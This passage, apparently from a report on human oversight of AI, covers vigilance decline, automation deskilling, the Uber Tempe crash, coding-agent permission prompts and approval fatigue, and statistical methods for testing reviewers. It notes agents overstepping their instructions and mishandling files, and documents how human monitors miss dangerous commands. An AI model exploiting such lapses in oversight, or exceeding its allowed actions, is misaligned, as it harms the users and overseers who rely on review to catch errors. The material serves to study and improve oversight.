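Attention can also fall during a shift. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance.

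The decline doesn't appear in every kind of checking. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial of more than a million women in English breast screening. Two people read each batch of mammograms, usually in the same order, so both might be tired when they reached the same cases. In half the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order. If fatigue had been causing many misses, reversing the order should have raised the cancer detection rate, but the rate was practically the same.

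A likely reason for the difference is that mammogram readers set their own pace and make a decision on every case, while Mackworth's participants waited for something to happen. A person who watches an AI agent work and steps in only when something goes wrong is more like Mackworth's participants.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator therefore has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, often in unusual conditions.

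Taking over an automated plant requires more skill than routine operation, but operators who rarely run the plant lose practice. They also need time to work out its current state, which they would already know if they had been controlling it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible.

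Part of this argument can be tested with colonoscopy AI, which marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

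The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. It had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the association remained after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations.

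It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a large change.

Even if the AI was responsible, three months probably didn't erode the skill of doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience, who were still working without AI on some days. They may instead have grown used to the markings and searched less actively when there were none. That would be a change of habit, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

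A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), fits this reading. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, which is not a significant difference. Three of the six did worse and three did better. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped.

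The two studies are compatible, because the interval in the Norwegian study includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Together they justify checking reviewers' unaided performance regularly, but they don't establish that AI destroys skill. Neither study tested Bainbridge's main worry about how people cope after years of hardly ever doing the task themselves.

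### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

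| Time before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down, away from the road |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects an object, then repeatedly changes its classification | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second | About to look up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down | Looking at the road |
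| Impact | Travelling at 39 mph | Has taken the wheel, but brakes only after the impact |

The system never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime.

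The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator to use. At 43 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard (at 7 metres per second squared) needs about 55 metres to stop. The car covers that distance in 2.9 seconds at 43 mph, so the operator needed the alert at least that long before impact to stop in time. An alert at the first detection would have left time to spare, but a system that alerted the operator to every object it couldn't classify would have produced many false alarms.

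The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against their growing complacency.

Several of Uber's choices had made the operator's job harder. Uber originally put two people in each car, but removed the second in late 2017. The remaining operator had to watch the road and label events on a screen. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. It recorded video of its operators, which would have revealed phone use, but rarely looked at it. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car, monitored their attention in real time and dropped the one-second delay.

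### Responsibility without control

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers by putting the blame on someone who had little control. Elish's main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on errors by operators and pilots who had been dealing with confusing automation.

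The Tempe operator is only a partial example, because she could have watched the road and didn't. But Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task, the kind on which people's attention is known to fail, and had then removed the safeguards that would have compensated for her lapses. Uber may therefore deserve more of the blame, even if she deserves some.

Before anything goes wrong, an organisation can check whether a reviewer's role is a moral crumple zone, meaning that the reviewer would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. It can put several trained reviewers through a realistic failure at the normal workload and count how many prevent the harm. If most fail, the job is at fault, and naming a responsible person only determines who will be blamed.

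### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers are among the first people to supervise AI agents all day. A coding agent writes and runs programs on the developer's computer and typically asks permission before running a command or changing a file.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

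The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because the developers had more material than they could review. That seems fair to the developers, but trusting the agent most on unfamiliar subjects leaves its work unchecked where they are least able to notice an error.

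Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of agent action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. This matters because actions such as deleting a database or reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

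Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review, but Wu and colleagues still found the link with awareness after adjusting for how much people used agents.

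### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 21% said they approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Testing whether they are paying attention requires showing them a command they should reject.

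In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People caught only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The opportunity, in the sense used earlier for correcting an AI, was 0.6%.

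The company was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may catch more dangerous prompts. Each tester saw only one such prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they were more common. Even if real developers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files partly to failures of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking permission.

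As a result, Anthropic introduced the automated check as an option in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

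### Remedies and their costs

EU aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. This schedule requires 50% more people to cover a post, unless screeners can do other useful work during the breaks. Shorter shifts are easiest to justify for people who wait and watch. For reviewers who decide case after case at their own pace, the mammography trial suggests testing whether performance declines before paying for shorter shifts.

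**Planted cases.** Airports also insert images of fictional weapons into the stream of real bags, which raises prevalence and keeps screeners in practice. The same images can later be used to measure performance. If a reviewer sees 200 cases a day, two of them harmful, adding 20 planted harmful cases raises prevalence from 1% to 10% and takes 40 minutes a day at two minutes each. If misses then fall from 30% to 16%, as in the 2005 experiment, the reviewer catches one more real harmful case every three or four days, at which point the planted cases have taken about two and a half hours. The reviewer will probably also block more harmless cases.

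Concentrating planted cases in short practice periods may work as well with less effort. In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback kept volunteers alert during later periods when targets were rare. Either way, the software has to remove planted cases before they can take effect, and the cases have to vary so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

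Adding a second independent reviewer doubles the review hours. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. In practice, the same cases tend to be hard for everyone. If the second reviewer catches only half of what the first missed, 15% of harmful cases still get through.

The rule for combining the two reviewers' verdicts matters as much. If either reviewer can block a case, false alarm rates of 5% each may add up to nearly 10%. If both must agree to block it, and their misses are unrelated, they will let through 51% of harmful cases, which is worse than one reviewer alone. The second reviewer must judge without seeing the first verdict, and each needs a defined task, or each may leave the work to the other. Because of its cost, double review suits a small number of grave decisions. EU law already requires it for some uses of biometric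 identification.

Reviewing an agent's requests in batches interrupts people less often but delays the work. It also tempts designers to add a button that approves the whole batch. Reviewers can also combine many decisions by approving a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although plans may just need changing more often. Approval offers no protection if the agent departs from the plan, so software has to block or flag actions outside it.

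Reviewers should get fewer prompts, reserved for serious actions that they can understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in existing products show only a raw command on a single line. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. So a prompt that states the effect, such as "deletes 4,000 customer records", is more likely to get attention.

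People still need to review a sample of the actions the filter allows, because otherwise nobody could see what it wrongly lets through. An early version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

Letting users write their own permission rules may not help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues report that rules written by the 113 participants blocked less of this overreach than approving each action or leaving the decisions to an automated reviewer. Most participants set their rules to "ask", then approved the overreach when the agent asked.

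Reviewers need permission to stop the system without consulting anyone, and an assurance that needless stops won't count against them. If a stop costs $2,000 and the incident it might prevent costs $100,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an incident is above 2%. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 stops will be needless. A manager who criticises reviewers for needless stops, or judges them by how many cases they clear, will teach them to wait until they are sure, and by then it may be too late to prevent the incident.

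## Measuring whether human involvement improves outcomes

Good staffing and a good interface make reviewers more likely to catch errors, but don't prove that they do. To learn whether its reviewers reduce harm, an organisation has to compare the results with what would have happened without them.

### Choosing the comparison

A full test compares four arrangements on the same kind of cases: the AI alone, people alone, people and AI together, and the AI with another safeguard that costs no more than the reviewers. Comparing the team with people alone shows whether the AI is worth buying, and comparing the team with the AI alone shows whether the reviewers are worth paying for. The fourth arrangement shows whether spending the same money on the other safeguard would prevent more harm.

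Leaving out a comparison with the AI working alone can change a study's conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without that last score, readers could conclude that the AI had little to offer. The score is not a reason for a hospital to remove its doctors, because a written case already contains the facts that a doctor would have to collect from a real patient.

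Anthropic's test with planted commands included the fourth kind of comparison, and the automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. A bank that spends $1,000 a day on reviewers could likewise find out the cost of adding a second monitor, or of adding a delay during which customers can cancel a change.

### Figures that don't show a benefit

Organisations often report how many AI outputs their reviewers override, but this count doesn't measure whether the overrides reduce errors. Suppose an AI is wrong on 60 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each override 60 of its answers, so both agree with it 94% of the time. The first corrects 45 errors but changes 15 right answers to wrong ones, which reduces the errors from 60 to 30. The second corrects 20 but changes 40 right answers to wrong ones, which increases the errors to 80.

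Changes in the agreement rate are just as ambiguous. If the rate rises from 94% to 99%, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its answers. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but only reference answers can show which explanation is right.

Reviewers' confidence isn't evidence of a benefit either. They rarely hear about the errors they missed, so they judge themselves by the ones they noticed. In the meal experiment described earlier, participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

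### Ability and willingness to object

The basic measures are the hit rate H, the share of harmful cases a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases the reviewer wrongly blocks. Both depend on how well the reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones and on how readily the reviewer blocks a case. *Signal detection theory* separates these two factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight.

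The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful cases look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

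d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is 1.04 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A reviewer with 85% hits and 5% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68 and a criterion of −½ × (1.04 − 1.64) = 0.30. A positive criterion means the reviewer is somewhat reluctant to object.

| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
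|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Equally able but more reluctant | 60% | 0.75% | 2.68 | 1.09 |
| Less able | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 |

The last two groups miss the same number of harmful cases but need different remedies. The reluctant group can already tell the cases apart, so the organisation should get them to object more readily, for example by no longer criticising needless stops. The less able group needs better evidence, more time or more training. If they only object more often, they will also block many more harmless cases.

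The criterion also shows how reviewers in effect weigh misses against false alarms. In this model, the ratio β from the discussion of rare errors equals e^(c × d′), which is about 18 for the reluctant group. At a prevalence of 1%, their threshold is best only if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss costs $200 and a wrong block costs $10, a miss is 20 times as bad, and the same reviewers would do better with a threshold that gave 77% hits and 2.6% false alarms.

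The formulas assume that a reviewer's impressions vary as much for harmful cases as for harmless ones, which may not be true. They also fail when a reviewer catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count.

Counting hits also requires knowing definitely whether an output was harmful. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A team testing whether reviewers catch unfair decisions has to choose one first, and the results apply only to that definition.

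### Measuring reliance

Signal detection treats the reviewer's verdict as a single step. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, look at how people change their minds. The person answers, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer, which provides two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
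- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The first measure shows how much of the override risk the person avoided, and the second how much of the opportunity they used. Suppose that in 1,000 cases there are 80 of the first kind and 40 of the second, and an organisation tests two screens:

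| | Switched to the AI's right answer | Kept their own right answer | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen without explanations | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 80 |
| Screen with explanations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 84 |

The second screen gives slightly better accuracy. But an organisation that hired reviewers to catch the AI's errors should choose the first, because with the second, reviewers abandon 28 of the 40 correct judgements they had made where the AI was wrong.

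Both measures require a record of the person's first answer. Asking for that answer makes people think before they see the advice, so the results may overstate how well people perform when the screen shows the advice immediately, as it would in normal use.

### Harm, time and affected groups

Hit rates count all harms equally. Suppose that of 100 harmful cases, 90 cost $100 each and 10 cost $10,000 each. Reviewers using one procedure catch 81 of the minor cases and 5 of the serious ones. Reviewers using another catch 72 of the minor cases and 8 of the serious ones. The first procedure has the higher hit rate, 86% against 80%, but the cases it misses cost $50,900, compared with $21,800 for the second.

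If all harms are about equally serious, the expected cost per case is

p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FB + tw

where p is the prevalence, M the cost of a missed harm, B the cost of a wrong block, t the review time and w the cost of that time. With harms of different sizes, the first term needs a separate calculation for each. People may disagree about M and B, so it helps to publish the result for several values.

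Review time should include escalations, second opinions and the time customers or patients spend waiting. A procedure that takes a reviewer one minute can still delay a payment for a day.

Overall figures can also hide worse results for some groups of people. The organisation needs separate hit and false-alarm rates for each group, since a reviewer might wrongly block 2% of one group's legitimate requests and 8% of another's. Small groups take longer to measure, because with only 25 harmful cases, a hit rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

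### Five ways to run the test

| Design | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | The team applies a new rule to old cases with known outcomes | People may judge differently under the new rule |
| Silent running | The AI processes live cases, but nobody sees its output | It doesn't show how the AI would affect people |
| Planted errors | The team mixes cases with known answers into normal work | The planted cases may be easier than real ones, and they raise prevalence |
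| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases or reviewers get the new arrangement | It has to be large if harm is rare |
| Staggered introduction | Sites adopt the arrangement on different dates, in random order | It needs several sites and an adjustment for changes over time |

Replay uses the fewest resources and suits an early decision about whether to continue. The results for CoDoC, the deferral system for medical images, came from replay.

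Silent running shows how the AI performs on current cases, but the reference answers are often incomplete. Suppose a mammography AI flags an image that both radiologists cleared. The woman has no biopsy, so the flag is recorded as a false alarm even if she has cancer. Following such women for two years would reveal some of these errors. Another solution is to act on the flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the radiologists never saw the AI's results, but an examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if they had cleared it. This keeps the radiologists' judgement independent while still checking for cancers they missed.

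Planting errors tests reviewers under their normal workload. It is the most practical design when real harms are rare or are discovered late, and it also shows whether a blocked action stays blocked.

Only the last two designs compare complete arrangements, including people's reactions to the AI. Randomisation makes the groups alike except for chance differences. Staggered introduction works when a site can't easily run two procedures at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a trial of AI in acute stroke care used it at four centres. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked comparison centres, which staggered start dates would have provided.

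### How many cases the test needs

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a new screen raises reviewers' hit rate from 75% to 85%. The usual formula for the number of harmful cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive finding at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250 harmful cases per group.

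Reviewers also have to read the harmless cases mixed in with the harmful ones. If 16% of cases are harmful, as among the bank's flagged account changes, each group needs about 1,560 cases to include about 250 harmful ones. If 1% are harmful, each group needs 25,000.

The formula treats every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. Multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ corrects for this, where m is the number of harmful cases per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer. With 25 harmful cases per reviewer and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2. Each group then needs 22 reviewers and 550 harmful cases, which requires about 3,440 cases in total if 16% are harmful, or 55,000 if 1% are.

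Giving each reviewer more cases improves precision only up to a point. With a ρ of 0.05, a group of fewer than 13 reviewers can't reach the required precision however many cases they read. A small team can have every reviewer use both screens, in random order, so that differences between reviewers largely cancel out.

### Correcting for planted cases

Planting harmful cases allows a much smaller test, but it also makes reviewers expect harm. In the mammogram study described earlier, radiologists missed a far smaller share of cancers when half the cases showed cancer than in their normal work. Reviewers' hit rate can therefore be higher in a test with many planted cases than in their ordinary work.

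If the change affects only reviewers' willingness to object, their false-alarm rate on ordinary days can be used to correct for it. The bank can measure this rate cheaply by investigating every change that reviewers block, since most of the other changes are harmless. It then combines the rate with the d′ from the planted session:

ordinary hit rate = Φ(d′ + z(F))

Φ reverses z, converting a position on the bell curve back into a share. Suppose reviewers score 85% hits and 5% false alarms in a session with many planted cases, so d′ is 2.68. On ordinary days they wrongly block 0.75% of harmless changes, and z(0.0075) is −2.43. Their ordinary hit rate is Φ(2.68 − 2.43), or about 60%. Reporting the 85% would understate the number of missed harms by more than half.

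This correction assumes that reviewers are equally able on ordinary days and that the planted cases are as hard as real ones. If low prevalence also makes reviewers search less thoroughly, the true hit rate is below 60%. The bank can test the first assumption by running a second session with far fewer planted cases and checking whether d′ stays the same. It also has to exclude the planted cases when calculating how much real harm reviewers prevented.

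### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested how a new division of labour between radiologists and AI affected patients' outcomes. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this double reading or to reading supported by AI.

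*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

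The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations with higher scores. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of each reading. But they could see the risk score throughout, so their first judgement was only partly independent.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group they would read. This made it unlikely that one group had better radiologists. But they knew which group they were reading, so they may have been more careful with one than the other.

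Detection was 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 participants, which was not quite statistically significant. The full trial found a clearer difference. The last outcome to arrive, and the trial's main one, was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts behind the rates:

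| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% refers to readings rather than hours, so the time saved would be smaller if each AI-supported reading took longer.

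The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, which The Telegraph India presented as a reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed only to show that the new procedure was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. Reliably detecting a true reduction of 12% would take about 590,000 women in each group.

The rise in the share found at screening also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore had no counterpart in the control group during the two years of follow-up. The AI probably found some of them early, before they would have appeared at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

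Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that most of the extra detections were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that detection of the lowest-grade early growths did not rise. But none of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so we don't yet know whether the new procedure saves lives. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Bloomberg that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for mortality because mortality takes so long to measure (The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*).

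MASAI is strong evidence that, in this programme, one radiologist with AI can replace two for most examinations. It can't show how much the remaining radiologist adds, because it had no AI-only group. A study in Singapore did include AI alone and, according to MIMS's *Is AI-assisted breast cancer screening cost-effective?*, concluded that it would bring greater health gains than AI-assisted reading, but at higher cost and with more false positives.

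The trial also can't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks. It used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) adds that the trial covered a single screening round and didn't record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether errors differ between racial or ethnic groups.

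### Giving radiologists the AI's opinion

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 2023) reports an experiment with a less encouraging result. Radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history.

The history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved the assessments, but uncertain ones made them worse. Radiologists also took longer when they had the predictions.

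Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal decision-maker who correctly combines the AI's information with the radiologist's own. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 6, and the AI reports a finding that would also multiply them by 6 on its own. If the two were independent, the odds would become 36 to 9, or an 80% chance. But if the AI has mostly reacted to the same shadow, its report might multiply the odds by only another 1.5, making them 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

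The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. MASAI partly follows this advice, since it used the AI's score to decide how many people would read each examination. But its radiologists also saw the AI's findings, and they did well. We can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from how the work was divided, because the two studies also used different images, AI systems and reference answers. MASAI's reference answers came from pathology reports, which are more reliable than a panel's opinion of an X-ray.

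### Treating review success as something to measure

Many plans for AI agents assume that a case is safe once it reaches a person. The READY method, which Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, gives the reviewer a success rate. For an agent whose finished work is either accepted automatically or sent to a person, the reliability of the whole system is

R = s·a + (1 − s)·aₕ

where s is the share accepted automatically, a is the accuracy of that share, and aₕ is the share of reviewed cases that end with a correct result.

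In their study of patient-record audits, Chatrath and colleagues didn't have anyone carry out the reviews. They assumed that aₕ was 90%, so the study doesn't show how reliable any of the systems would be with real reviewers. But they also calculated the lowest review success at which each system would still meet a 76% reliability target with 95% confidence:

| System | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability if review succeeds 90% of the time | Lowest review success that meets the target |
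|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | none |

A hospital can test its own reviewers and compare their success rate with the last column. If they reach the right result on 80 of 100 audits that the rule would send them, the hospital can be 95% confident that their true success rate is at least 72%. That is enough for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but not for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6-Luna.

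GLM-5.2 wouldn't qualify even if human review were perfect. It sent so few cases to people that its reliability depended almost entirely on the work it accepted automatically, and that work was not clearly good enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so no threshold could separate its cases finely enough, and it met the target only by sending every case to a person.

The test has to use the cases that the rule sends to review, because they are harder than average. If Sonnet 5 was as accurate on the test half of the data as on the other half, it was right on only about 46% of these audits. A reviewer who approved everything would have the same success rate, so this is also the AI-alone baseline.

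A rule is also more likely to meet its target on new cases if it had to beat that target by some margin on the cases used to choose it. Chatrath and colleagues found that rules that only just met a target on the original cases met it on new ones 46% of the time. When they required a margin of 5 percentage points on the original cases, 95% of the rules met the target on new ones.

### Measuring after deployment

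A good result before deployment can become outdated when the AI, the reviewers or the cases change. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that did poorly in independent testing. Its area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Clinicians using it had not noticed, probably because each saw too few cases to recognise a pattern.

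An update to the AI can also change how work is divided between it and humans, even if no one intends that. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, while the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore read more of the screen-detected cancers but about the same number of interval cancers. The trial didn't test how radiologists would work with the newer version, although the update looks like an improvement.

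Retesting everything after every change would be expensive. Chatrath and colleagues suggest matching the work to the change:

- If only the reliability target, the cost or the estimate of review success changes, the team recalculates the result from existing records.
- If the definition of a correct result changes, the team rescores saved runs, provided the records contain what the new definition requires.
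- If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, the team runs the agent again and repeats the test on new cases.

This works only if each result is recorded with the versions that produced it. New reviewers or a higher workload are also reasons to measure review success again.

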